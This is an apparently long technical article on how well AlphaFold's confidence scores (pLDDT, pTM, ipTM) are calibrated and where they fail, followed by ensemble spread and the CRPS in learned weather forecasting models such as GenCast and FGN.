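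AlphaFold can't measure these distances without the true structure, so it uses the error distributions from the PAE head instead. Let e_ij be the error at residue j when the structures are aligned on residue i. Then

pTM = max_i (1/N) Σ_j E[1 / (1 + (e_ij/d₀)²)]

where E means the average over the predicted distribution of e_ij. In other words, AlphaFold tries each residue as the alignment point, averages the expected contributions of all the residues, and keeps the best result.

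For a protein of 400 residues, d₀ is about 7.2 Å. If the protein has two domains of equal size, and AlphaFold predicts errors of exactly 1 Å within a domain and 20 Å between domains, residues in the same domain as the alignment point contribute 0.98 each and the others contribute 0.12, so pTM, their average, is about 0.55. If the domains instead have 340 and 60 residues, the best alignment point is in the larger one, and pTM rises to 0.85, even though the predicted error between the domains is the same.

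A model can therefore have a high pTM even if a small domain is badly placed. *Benchmarking of AlphaFold2 accuracy self-estimates as indicators of empirical model quality* (Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin, 2024) cites a report from the 2022 CASP contest that up to a third of models with a pTM above 0.8 had the wrong domain orientation. Readers interested in a particular pair of domains can check the PAE between them.

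### What changed in AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts structures that can include DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins. It generates them by diffusion, starting from random atom positions and removing the noise over many steps. Diffusion made the confidence estimates harder to train. AlphaFold 2 builds a complete structure in every round of training, so the training program can measure its errors immediately. A diffusion network is normally trained on one step at a time, in which it receives a real structure with noise added and predicts the original. Because the input contains information about the real structure, the network's errors in training are a poor guide to those it would make when starting from noise alone.

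The developers solved this by adding a short "rollout" to training, in which the diffusion network goes from noise to a finished structure in 20 large steps instead of the usual 200. The training program compares this structure with the experimental one, and a confidence module learns to predict the errors. The module takes both the finished structure and the network's internal table as input, so it can give different scores to different structures generated for the same protein. Its outputs include pLDDT, PAE and a new estimate of the error in the distance between each pair of residues. Unlike in AlphaFold 2, the confidence penalty adjusts only the confidence module.

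The module learns from 20-step structures, which are coarser than the 200-step structures users receive. Its estimates could be calibrated on the coarser structures but slightly off on the final ones, so they need to be checked separately on the final ones. The calibration results below all come from AlphaFold 2 and may not apply to this module.

According to EMBL-EBI, AlphaFold 3 gives pLDDT for individual atoms, and its public server returns five structures per job. The server ranks them by a score that combines two overall confidence measures with a penalty for clashing atoms and a term that discourages false helices in disordered regions. EMBL-EBI recommends using this score only for ranking, because the extra terms aren't estimates of accuracy.

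### Calibration on recent structures

To test pLDDT, Jumper and colleagues used 10,795 protein chains whose structures appeared after the training data ended. They kept only one chain from each group of similar sequences, so that heavily studied proteins wouldn't dominate the result. The line that best fits the relation between a chain's pLDDT and its measured score is

lDDT-Cα = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

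On this line, chains with a pLDDT of 90 have an average lDDT-Cα of 88.6, and those with a pLDDT of 50 average 48.7, so the forecasts are about one point too high throughout the range. The correlation (Pearson's r) was 0.76, where 1 would mean that every chain lay exactly on the line. For pTM, the fit was TM = 0.98 × pTM + 0.07, with r = 0.85. Actual TM-scores were slightly higher than forecast, averaging 0.85 when pTM was 0.8.

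Opposite errors in different parts of a chain could cancel out in its average, so Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues also compared pLDDT with lDDT-Cα for individual residues, about 2.76 million from 10,215 recent chains. They found lDDT-Cα = 0.967 × pLDDT + 1.9, with r = 0.73. This line gives an lDDT-Cα of 88.9 at a pLDDT of 90 and 50.3 at a pLDDT of 50, so the residue scores are also close to calibrated on average.

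They also tested pTM on 151 long chains without a close match among earlier structures and found r = 0.84. Some of the worst forecasts were real failures, but others may have been correct predictions of a different shape that the protein can take. The most overconfident forecast appeared to be one of these. A PDB entry shows only the shape that one experiment captured, so a mismatch can reflect the limits of the entry as well as an error in the prediction.

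The slope and intercept of these lines describe averages, while r describes how close individual cases fall to the lines. If AlphaFold added 20 points to every pLDDT, r would stay at 0.76 but the calibration would be very poor. In the Brier score decomposition, r relates to resolution. For calibrated forecasts, r² equals resolution divided by uncertainty. Squaring 0.76 shows that pLDDT accounts for about 58% of the variance in accuracy between chains.

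Suppose lDDT-Cα varies between chains with a standard deviation of 10 points. Someone who predicted the average score for every chain would typically be off by about 10 points. Using pLDDT would reduce this error to 10 × √0.42, or about 6.5 points. That is clearly useful, but a chain with a pLDDT of 80 could easily have an lDDT-Cα of 73 or 86. A biologist who chooses a thousand proteins by pLDDT can therefore be fairly sure of their average quality, but much less sure of the quality of any single protein.

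These tests cover only residues whose position an experiment has determined. Many proteins have disordered stretches, which have no stable shape and so no true structure to compare with a prediction. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues measured how well a low pLDDT identifies disorder, using a benchmark of 178,124 residues. The AUROC was 0.897, competitive with the best specialised program they tested. A separate AlphaFold head that estimates whether an experiment would reveal a residue's position did slightly better, at 0.921. The researchers recommend reading long stretches with a pLDDT below 50 as a prediction of disorder and ignoring the shape AlphaFold predicts for them.

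### Single chains and complexes

Liam McGuffin's group at the University of Reading, which builds independent programs for judging predicted structures, tested AlphaFold's scores on proteins from the 2022 CASP contest (Edmunds et al.). For single chains, the correlation between pLDDT and lDDT-Cα was 0.97, much higher than the 0.76 in the original test, but the sample was 490 models of only 26 proteins. Models of the same protein tend to have similar scores, and correlation also rises when a sample contains both very easy and very hard cases. This is good evidence that pLDDT separates easy proteins from hard ones, but it doesn't replace the original estimate, which came from a much larger sample. pLDDT was also slightly lower than lDDT-Cα on average, so it showed no sign of overconfidence.

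The scores were less reliable for complexes, in which several chains fit together. Edmunds and colleagues found correlations of 0.67 for pLDDT and 0.70 for pTM in models of 38 complexes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest overestimates were 0.74 for pLDDT and 0.65 for pTM. On average, pTM wasn't too high, because underestimates for good models offset overestimates for poor ones.

Some of this pattern would appear even if the score were calibrated, because Edmunds and colleagues sorted the models by their measured quality. Any imperfect score will then look too high for models that turned out badly and too low for those that turned out well. Sorting by pTM instead would test calibration more fairly. The average excess in pLDDT is also hard to interpret, because the measured score for complexes counted all atoms, whereas pLDDT predicts a score based on Cα atoms. But individual overestimates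 of 0.65 and 0.74 are serious errors for anyone relying on those models.

Edmunds and colleagues also tested how well the scores rank five competing models of the same protein. Random guessing would put 20% of the models in the correct place. Ranking by pLDDT placed 34% correctly for single chains and 28% for complexes, while ranking by pTM placed 31% correctly for complexes. The group's own program for complexes, ModFOLDdock, placed 34% correctly when they judged models by TM-score and 43% when they judged them by lDDT. Their program for single chains placed 27% correctly, fewer than pLDDT. AlphaFold's scores are thus better for distinguishing easy proteins from hard ones than for choosing between several models of the same protein.

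### Position errors at high confidence

When an AlphaFold prediction disagrees with a deposited structure, the prediction might be right, because the deposited structure is itself someone's interpretation of experimental data. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. They compared predictions and deposited structures with 102 high-quality electron density maps, which show where X-ray measurements locate the electrons in a crystal. They had built the maps without any information from the deposited structures. The deposited structures matched the maps much better than the predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56, so the disagreements generally weren't due to errors in the deposited structures.

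Terwilliger and colleagues then superimposed each prediction on the deposited structure and measured the distances between matching Cα atoms. For comparison, they did the same with pairs of crystal structures of the same molecules packed differently.

| pLDDT | Share of residues | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
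| 70 to 80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Pairs of crystal structures | – | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The errors rise steadily as pLDDT falls, so the score ranks residues usefully even by this different measure. The figures for the lower bands are less certain because only 4% of the residues had a pLDDT below 80. The sample was also much easier for AlphaFold than human proteins as a whole, in which only 36% of residues have a pLDDT above 90.

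The last row shows how much a protein's shape can vary between crystals. Two experiments disagree by more than 2 Å on 5% of atoms, so one shouldn't expect AlphaFold's figure to be zero. But the residues it predicts with the most confidence are off by more than 2 Å twice as often, and their median error is also twice as large. Most of the errors are small, but a few are very large. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend looking at both the median and the share of large errors, because a single average would describe neither the small errors nor the large ones well.

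pLDDT forecasts each residue's lDDT, which measures how well the prediction preserves the residue's distances to nearby residues. Terwilliger and colleagues instead measured how far residues were out of position after superimposing the whole predicted structure on the experimental one. If a domain has shifted by 3 Å as a unit, every residue in it can have a perfect lDDT and still be 3 Å out of place. An error of more than 2 Å in 10% of residues with a pLDDT above 90 therefore doesn't mean that pLDDT is overconfident.

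Their measurements suggest that such shifts are common. In the parts of the predictions with a pLDDT above 70, the distance between two atoms 4 to 8 Å apart was typically off by 0.1 Å, which is also the typical difference between pairs of crystal structures. For atoms 48 to 52 Å apart, AlphaFold's typical error was 0.7 Å, while the crystal pairs typically differed by 0.4 Å. Small local errors add up across a protein, even when each is too small to lower the lDDT.

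Terwilliger and colleagues also corrected for these long-range distortions by smoothly warping each prediction towards the deposited structure, which reduced the median difference from 1.0 Å to 0.4 Å. The same correction reduced the difference between pairs of crystal structures from 0.6 Å to 0.4 Å. After correction, then, a typical prediction was as close to the deposited structure as another crystal structure would be.

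Some confident errors are of a different kind. In one protein, AlphaFold gave very high confidence (pLDDT above 90) to a stretch of six residues whose predicted backbone clearly missed the density map, while the deposited structure fitted it closely. A score can be calibrated despite some errors like this, as long as they are rare enough that average accuracy still matches the score.

AlphaFold also makes errors in side chains, which lDDT-Cα doesn't measure. Side chains stick out from the backbone and are often involved in the protein's chemistry. To judge them separately from the backbone, Terwilliger and colleagues attached AlphaFold's side chains to the deposited backbone. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of the side chains had a substantially different shape from the deposited ones, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the density map. For crystal pairs, the figures were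 6% and 2%.

They then checked 733 residues that the publications describing these structures had mentioned by name, usually for their role in how the protein works. AlphaFold's side chains were incompatible with the data for 53 of them, also 7%. A drug designer studying how a molecule fits against such side chains would need to check them by experiment, even where pLDDT is high.

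## Where AlphaFold's confidence fails

On natural proteins with solved structures, pLDDT is close to calibrated on average. DeepMind trained it on the same kind of protein, so this result shows little about how it behaves on other kinds. Researchers have since tested AlphaFold on artificial sequences, proteins that can change shape, and proteins with altered binding sites. They found high scores on predictions that are probably wrong and low scores on some that are right.

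### Repeats of random sequences

In a β-solenoid, a protein chain winds into a long coil, with each turn stacked on the one before. While studying mucin 22, a human protein with a repetitive sequence, biochemists at the University of Liverpool shuffled part of the sequence into a random unit of 20 residues and repeated that unit ten times. AlphaFold 2 predicted a β-solenoid with an average pLDDT of 90.3, higher than the 77.6 it gives the solenoid part of the natural protein. The prediction was suspicious because it stacked negatively charged residues in the core, where they would repel each other.

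Pratt, Elliott and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures* by testing 78 random sequence units of 5 to 30 residues, each repeated ten times. AlphaFold 2 predicted β-solenoids for 32 of them, with an average pLDDT of 76.7. Six scored above 90.

Nobody has made these proteins in a laboratory, so the evidence against the predictions is indirect. Verify3D, a program that rates how well each amino acid suits its surroundings based on known structures, gave 20 of the 32 models an average score below 0.1, and 16 of those 20 had a pLDDT above 70. All seven natural β-solenoids that the researchers tried scored above 0.1. A program that predicts disorder rated eight of the 32 sequences as likely to have no stable shape, and seven of those eight had a pLDDT above 70.

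Pratt and colleagues also simulated the movement of the atoms in two models that had high confidence scores and stacked charges. One twisted and the other began to unfold around the charges, while a natural β-solenoid stayed stable. For another sequence, AlphaFold 2 produced five conflicting models. The top-ranked one was a β-solenoid with a pLDDT of 91.9, and the next was a long helix with a pLDDT of 87.2. None of these checks is decisive alone, but together they make it likely that many of the high scores are wrong.

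AlphaFold 3 predicted 44 β-solenoids from the same 78 sequences, even more than AlphaFold 2, but with much lower confidence. Their average pLDDT was only 60.9. A user who kept only the solenoids scoring above 80 would keep two from AlphaFold 3 and 16 from AlphaFold 2.

The cause in AlphaFold 2 is uncertain. Some natural β-solenoids have stacks of negative charges, held together by calcium ions. AlphaFold 2's input doesn't include the ions, so it may have learned that such stacks are normal in this shape. This wouldn't explain other faults in the predicted structures, such as water-repelling residues on the outside.

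Unfamiliar sequences don't always get high scores. Pratt and colleagues cite earlier work in which AlphaFold 2 often predicted long helices for purely random sequences, but was highly confident only about some of the shortest. The problem may also be rare in natural proteins, whose repeats have usually diverged in sequence. For four natural families with diverged repeats, AlphaFold 2 and three other programs all predicted a β-solenoid, with similar confidence.

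*Fold or flop* looked for implausible structures in AlphaFold 2's models of 23,393 human proteins. It introduced a score called abstraqt, which compares how tightly the chain packs around each residue with examples labelled plausible or implausible. In 3,711 models (15.8%), at least a tenth of the residues had a pLDDT of 70 or more but an abstraqt score of 0.3 or less out of 1. In 480 models (2.1%), at least half did. Most of the residues on which the two scores disagreed were in long, bent helices. Standard checks of local geometry tend to miss these because each short piece of the helix looks normal.

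These figures count disagreements between two scores, so 15.8% isn't an error rate. The labels used to train abstraqt came partly from geometric rules and a disorder predictor, and were too uncertain for its developers to calculate its accuracy. Some of the long helices may also be real, because certain disordered regions become helices when they bind to another molecule.

### Proteins with more than one structure

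Fold-switching proteins have two stable shapes in which part of the chain folds quite differently. One end of RfaH, a bacterial protein that helps control how genes are read, is normally a bundle of helices, but it refolds into a β-sheet when RfaH binds to the cell's gene-copying machinery and a particular DNA sequence. In *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, Lee and Porter (2026) estimate that perhaps 4–5% of proteins switch folds, too few for poor confidence estimates on them to affect overall calibration much.

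*AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested AlphaFold on 92 fold switchers, proteins that can take two different shapes. Both shapes of each protein were already in the PDB and, in most cases, probably in AlphaFold's training data. The researchers generated more than 280,000 structures with AlphaFold 3 and several versions of AlphaFold 2, and counted a success when a method produced both shapes of a protein. The methods combined succeeded for 32 proteins (35%), and AlphaFold 3 alone succeeded for seven.

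The most successful method was AF-cluster, which succeeded on 18 proteins. It divides AlphaFold 2's usual set of related sequences into groups of similar ones and runs the program on each group separately, because some groups may contain evidence for the second shape.

Choosing AF-cluster structures by confidence made the selection worse. About 30% of all the structures matched neither known shape, compared with nearly 70% of those ranked highest by confidence. Choosing this way also discarded correct predictions. AF-cluster had found the less frequently predicted shape for 18 proteins, but the high-confidence structures included it for only seven of them.

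Some of the unmatched structures could be real shapes that no experiment has captured, such as intermediates between the two folds. Chakravarty and colleagues looked for evidence of this in two well-studied proteins and found none. A confident prediction for RfaH had a β-sheet where the known intermediate tends towards a helix. None of about 1,400 models of the enzyme PimA resembled either of its two known intermediates.

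A correct second shape can get a low score partly because each of pLDDT's training labels comes from a single deposited structure. Suppose 90% of the relevant PDB entries show shape A and 10% show shape B. Suppose also that a correct prediction has an lDDT of 90 against its own shape and 40 against the other. The expected scores are then

shape A: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85

shape B: 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 90 = 45

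Both numbers are calibrated forecasts of the score against a randomly chosen entry. But a biologist looking for the second shape would see a pLDDT of only 45 on a perfect prediction of it. A mixture of the two shapes that scored 60 against either one would rank above that perfect prediction, even though the protein never takes the mixed form.

This arithmetic doesn't explain why a structure that matches neither shape would outrank the common one. Part of the reason may be that AF-cluster's groups often contain ten sequences or fewer, while AlphaFold 2 needs about 32 for reliable predictions. But small groups can't be the whole explanation, because Chakravarty and colleagues saw a similar trend when they ran AlphaFold 2 with its standard settings.

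They then tested seven proteins whose second structure was not in the training data, generating about 280,000 more predictions. Five were distant relatives of RfaH. Another was Sa1, a designed protein that changes shape with temperature. The last was BCCIPα, a human protein whose sequence is 80% identical to that of BCCIPβ but whose measured structure is completely different. AlphaFold captured only one of the seven, the RfaH relative most similar to the original.

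For Sa1, 98.8% of the AF-cluster predictions matched one of its two shapes, and none matched the other. For BCCIPα, 54% matched the structure of BCCIPβ, which was in the PDB, and none matched the measured structure of BCCIPα. The BCCIPα case is less clear than the others because no one has shown that the protein switches folds, and experimenters solved its structure while it was attached to another protein. Seven proteins are too few to give a reliable failure rate.

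### Evidence for memorised structures

These failures could arise because AlphaFold reproduces structures from its training data instead of working out new ones. To test this, Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold 2 only the sequence of RfaH's switching end, with no related sequences. All 25 resulting models were helical, like the same segment in the PDB entry for the complete, inactive protein. In experiments, the isolated segment folds into a β-sheet.

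Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, ran a more direct test with CFold, which has the same network design as AlphaFold 2 but which Bryant and Noé trained on structures chosen to leave out alternative shapes. Schafer and Porter used it to generate at least 1,300 structures for each of eight fold switchers. CFold's training data lacked the alternative shape for seven of them, and CFold predicted only one of those seven shapes accurately and with high confidence.

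Both shapes of the eighth protein were in the training data, and CFold predicted both. But it also predicted a structure that matched neither, with a confidence of 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the correct helical shape. Training on a correct structure therefore didn't guarantee that CFold would rank it first.

CFold was also trained on fewer structures than AlphaFold 2, which might have weakened it overall. Schafer and Porter doubt this, because earlier work found that the AlphaFold 2 design performs nearly as well with 10,000 training structures as with over 100,000, and CFold had more than 50,000.

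Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who developed AF-cluster, disagree with the memorisation account and argue that AlphaFold 2 infers the second shape from positions that tend to change together across related sequences. When they scrambled that information in 12 groups of sequences that had worked well, AlphaFold 2 predicted the right shapes less often. Lee and Porter gave the same 12 groups to CFold, and none of its 1,200 structures matched an experimental structure.

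The two results are compatible if AlphaFold 2 uses the information in the sequences but also needs the shape to have been in its training data. The evidence for memorisation comes largely from one laboratory, Lauren Porter's at the US National Library of Medicine, and applies mainly to large changes of fold. In a broader test that included smaller movements, CFold predicted 57% of the alternative shapes that were not in its training data.

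### Altered binding sites

Many proteins work by binding a small molecule, called a ligand, and most drugs are ligands. AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models predict the structure of a protein together with its ligand. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether the predictions of four of these models would reflect the destruction of a binding site.

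Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They took the 11 residues that touch the ATP and replaced them in three ways: with glycine, which has almost no side chain; with phenylalanine, whose bulky side chains fill the pocket; and with residues of very different size and polarity. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in each version of the site.

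| CDK2 binding site | Simulated probability that ATP is bound |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.61 |
| Replaced with glycine | 0.42 |
| Filled with phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| Replaced with dissimilar residues | 0.00 |

All four models left ATP in the glycine version of the site. The simulations suggest this is defensible, because ATP can still touch the protein's backbone there. The other two versions should have driven ATP out, but two of the models kept it entirely inside the site packed with phenylalanine, and the other two moved it only partly. When the site had dissimilar residues, the models again placed ATP in its original position, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

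Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand complexes with the same three kinds of replacement. In each case, more than half of the ligands it had originally placed correctly stayed within 2 Å of their old position. High confidence made little difference. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80, AlphaFold 3 put the ligand in its original position 78% of the time before the replacements and 42% to 52% of the time after. If CDK2 is typical, most of these positions are impossible in the filled and dissimilar sites. High confidence can therefore accompany an impossible position, but the percentages don't measure how far each complex's score fell.

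The likely cause is that changing a few residues in a long protein barely affects AlphaFold's search for related sequences, so the program works from almost the same evidence. Small changes can also alter AlphaFold 2's predictions too much. *Fold or flop* cites a study that searched for misleading sequences and found some in which changing only five residues drastically changed the predicted structure, often with similar confidence.

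### Complexes unlike the training data

In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on real complexes rather than artificially destroyed binding sites. The 2,600 complexes became public after the models' training data ended. For each one, the researchers found the most similar complex in the training data, comparing both the binding pocket and the ligand's position in it. All four models became less accurate as this similarity fell. The models usually found the right pocket but often put an unfamiliar ligand in the wrong position within it.

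Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether confidence could still separate right predictions from wrong ones. They used ipTM, a score for how well the parts of a complex fit together, and chose the best threshold for each model. They applied it to equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions at each level of similarity to the training data, so guessing would be right half the time. The threshold was right less than 75% of the time for three of the models, including AlphaFold 3, and 70% to 90% of the time for the fourth, Boltz-1. These figures didn't depend on similarity.

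A high score can be less trustworthy for some complexes than for others, even if the score separates correct predictions from wrong ones equally well in both groups. Suppose the model is right on 80% of familiar complexes and 20% of unfamiliar ones (figures invented for illustration), and a threshold accepts 75% of correct predictions and 25% of wrong ones in each group.

| Out of 100 predictions | Familiar complexes | Unfamiliar complexes |
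|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 20 |
| Correct and above the threshold | 60 | 15 |
| Wrong and above the threshold | 5 | 20 |
| Share correct among those above the threshold | 92% | 43% |

In this example, confidence falls with accuracy, but not far enough. Predictions above the threshold drop from 65 to 35, while correct predictions drop from 80 to 20. A drug designer who trusted the same score in both situations would be right 92% of the time in the first and less than half the time in the second.

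The thresholds also varied between models, from 0.75 for Chai-1 to 0.99 for Protenix, with AlphaFold 3 at 0.92. An ipTM of 0.9 would be above the threshold for Chai-1 but below it for the other three models.

Confidence was even less useful for choosing among predictions of the same complex. Each model produced 25 structures per complex, and the top-ranked one was usually not much better than one picked at random. The set often included a better structure that was ranked lower.

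More training data hasn't solved the problem so far. Boltz-2, a later model, was trained on nearly two more years of PDB entries, so more complexes were familiar to it, but it did no better on unfamiliar ones. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* reports a similar pattern for peptides, which are short protein chains. Boltz-2 was the most accurate model on a set that overlapped with its training data, but was slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on complexes without that overlap.

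### Low scores on correct predictions

*Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (Cazals and Sarti, 2026) reports that 30% to 40% of residues have a pLDDT below 70 in many of the species that biologists study most. Many of these residues are in disordered regions, where a low score is appropriate. But *Fold or flop* notes that many low-scoring residues lie deep inside a protein or outside any longer low-scoring stretch, which disorder doesn't easily explain.

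*Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (Williams, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts low-pLDDT residues by how closely they pack against the rest of the protein and how realistic their geometry is. "Barbed wire", at one extreme, consists of wide loops that touch almost nothing and have physically impossible bond angles. The positions of these atoms are meaningless, but the loops are a good sign of disorder. "Near-predictive" regions, at the other extreme, are compact and have few geometric faults, so they look like ordinary folded protein despite their low scores. "Pseudostructure" falls between the two and consists of stray helices and strands with reasonable geometry but little contact with the rest of the protein.

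AlphaFold 2's models of human proteins included 551 with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues. Only 35 of these had an experimental structure covering enough of the low-scoring residues for a comparison. The best matches included two parts of eIF3, a large complex that helps cells start making proteins. AlphaFold 2 had given one part low scores and the other very low scores, but both predictions aligned very well with a structure from electron microscopy, so a biologist who discarded everything below 70 would have lost two good models.

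The few matches show that packing and geometry contain information about accuracy beyond pLDDT, which could help separate good predictions from bad ones with similar scores. They don't show that pLDDT is underconfident in general, because a calibrated score is right only on average.

Some regions with middling scores may fold only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues looked at regions known to be disordered alone but ordered when bound to a partner, and found that near-predictive regions overlapped with these more than barbed wire did. They also cite Alderson and colleagues (2023), who found that AlphaFold 2 can give such regions high scores. A high score may be correct for the bound shape but would mislead someone studying the protein alone.

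### The question in training and the question users ask

pLDDT estimates how well a prediction would match an experimental structure like those in the training data. Users often want to know something else, such as whether a new sequence will fold at all, what other shapes a protein can take, or whether a drug will still bind after a mutation. A high score doesn't directly answer any of these questions.

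Training on the PDB also provides little direct evidence about sequences that never fold or ligands that never bind, though users need confidence estimates for these cases too. Every residue with a training label for pLDDT held still enough for someone to determine its position, and a deposited protein–ligand complex shows a ligand that did bind. Low pLDDT still identifies disorder well, but this is a side effect of the training.

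The mismatch between users' questions and the training question doesn't explain every failure. Škrinjar and colleagues tested complexes with experimental structures, where users and training both ask whether the prediction matches the experiment. Confidence still separated right from wrong predictions only moderately well. The mismatch doesn't explain the failure on BCCIPα either, which AlphaFold confused with a closely related protein. These are failures to generalise, and asking a more careful question wouldn't avoid them.

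Better confidence estimates can help even when the predictions themselves don't improve. AlphaFold 3's lower scores for the doubtful β-solenoids helped in this way. Among the four co-folding models, Boltz-1's confidence scores were the best at identifying the model's own errors. Boltz-1 was no more accurate overall than the others, but its developers had redesigned the part that estimates confidence.

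## Ensemble spread in learned weather models

AlphaFold makes one prediction and attaches a score to it. Weather forecasters usually estimate error by running many forecasts of the same days and comparing how far they diverge. Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere, so every forecast starts from an imperfect estimate of the current weather, and small errors in that estimate can become large within days. The forecasting model adds its own errors. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) accounts for both kinds of error by running its physics-based model 50 times, from slightly different starting states and with small random changes to the calculations. If 15 of the 50 forecasts (or "members") have rain in a city on Friday, the ensemble gives a 30% chance of rain there. If the 50 temperatures for Friday lie within a degree of each other, the forecasters expect a small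 error.

Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019, shows how the spread changes as an event approaches. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) presents forecasts of its path from DeepMind's learned ensemble model of the same name. A week before landfall, the ensemble members predicted a wide range of tracks, but by a day before, the tracks nearly coincided. The estimate of error exists only in the variation among members, so it is less obvious than with pLDDT that the system asserts anything about its own reliability.

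GenCast learned from 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics model. For each date, ERA5 contains only the weather that happened, so a learned model has to use many similar situations to infer the range of weather that could have happened. Similarly, a confidence head trained only on labels of 0 or 1 can learn that a group of answers is 70% reliable.

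### Why perturbing a single best forecast gives too little spread

The first generation of learned weather models made a single forecast rather than an ensemble, and their developers trained them to minimise the mean squared error, which rewards blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring winds of 20 m/s to either of two towns and will leave the other calm. A forecast that commits to one town has no error half the time. The other half, it predicts a storm in the wrong town and misses the real one, so its squared errors add up to 400 + 400 = 800. Its average is 400. A forecast of 10 m/s for both towns always has squared errors of 100 + 100 = 200. The network therefore learns to forecast a weaker wind in both towns, which is the average of the two possible outcomes but not one of them.

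Running such a network many times from slightly different starting states produces an ensemble that varies less than the weather does, because each run gives an average. Suppose the temperature ten days after any given starting state (as coarsely as the network's input describes it) varies with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and changing the starting state within measurement error moves the average outcome with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The total uncertainty is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 °C. The ensemble's spread is only 1 °C, because it includes only the variation that comes from changing the starting state.

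Price and colleagues made an ensemble from GraphCast, DeepMind's earlier single-forecast model, by perturbing the starting state. The usual perturbations gave too little spread, so they added extra random ones, but the ensemble was still consistently overconfident. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) report in *AIFS-CRPS* that ensembles made by training several single-forecast networks and combining them also tend to have too little spread.

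### Three ways to generate an ensemble

GenCast is a diffusion model, like the part of AlphaFold 3 that generates structures. It produces a member as follows:

1. The network receives the global weather now and 12 hours earlier.
2. Starting from random noise, it refines a candidate for the change over the next 12 hours in many small steps.
3. The program adds this change to the current weather, which gives the next state.
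4. It feeds that state back in and repeats the process 30 times, for a 15-day forecast.

GenCast can generate another ensemble member just by drawing fresh noise. DeepMind trained it on single 12-hour steps, and the training loss had no term for the spread of the finished forecasts. If the network has learned which states can follow the current one and how often each does, its samples will vary as much as the weather does. Each member looks as sharp as real weather even 15 days ahead, though the average of the members is blurred.

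The second DeepMind model, FGN (for "functional generative networks"), perturbs the network instead of refining noise. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained four networks separately from different random initial parameters. The networks' forecasts tend to differ where the training data don't determine the right forecast, and these differences represent uncertainty about the model. The team also draws 32 random numbers at every forecast step and feeds them into layers throughout the network, which in effect slightly changes its parameters. This represents the randomness that would remain even with a perfect model of such coarse data. Each network produces 14 of the ensemble's 56 members. FGN needs one pass through the network per step, while GenCast needs many, and it produces a 15-day forecast about eight times faster.

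When an ensemble combines separately trained networks, a fault in one of them can add spread that doesn't reflect uncertainty about the weather. During development, one of FGN's networks produced several unstable forecasts, and Alet and colleagues had to retrain it. If they had missed the problem, that network would have supplied a quarter of the forecasts in every ensemble.

AIFS-CRPS, ECMWF's own learned ensemble model, also feeds random numbers into the network, but it draws separate ones for each location. During training, it makes two or four forecasts from the same starting state, and the training program scores them as a small ensemble against what happened, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Alet and colleagues also used for FGN. CRPS penalizes both models whenever their spread is wrong, whereas GenCast acquires its spread indirectly, by learning to imitate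 weather.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS extends the Brier score from events to quantities. For any threshold z, an ensemble gives a probability that the temperature will be z or lower, namely the share of members at or below z. One can compare that probability with what happened, square the gap, and add up the results over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

Here F(z) is the share of members at or below z, y is the observed value, and 1{z ≥ y} equals 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Suppose three members forecast 14, 16 and 21 °C, and the observed temperature is 19 °C.

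| Thresholds | Share of members at or below | Observed value at or below | Squared gap | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 °C | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 16 to 19 °C | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 19 to 21 °C | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 2 | 0.22 |

The total is 1.78 °C, and lower is better. For an ensemble of M members x₁ to x_M, the integral has a simpler form:

CRPS = (1/M) Σ_j |x_j − y| − (1/2M²) Σ_j Σ_k |x_j − x_k|

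The first term is the members' average distance from the truth, (5 + 3 + 2)/3 = 3.33. The second term lowers the score according to how far apart the members are. The three pairs differ by 2, 7 and 5 degrees, and the double sum counts each pair twice, so this term is 28/18 = 1.56. Subtracting it from the first gives 1.78 again.

Three members that all forecast 17 °C, the average of the original three, would receive no credit for spread and would score 2.00. Members at 7, 17 and 27 °C would score 2.89. On this occasion, a moderate spread scores better than no spread or a large one. If the temperature had been 17 °C, the three identical members would have scored a perfect 0 and the original ensemble 1.11. Over many occasions, an ensemble gets the best expected score when its members vary as the outcomes do, because the CRPS is a strictly proper scoring rule.

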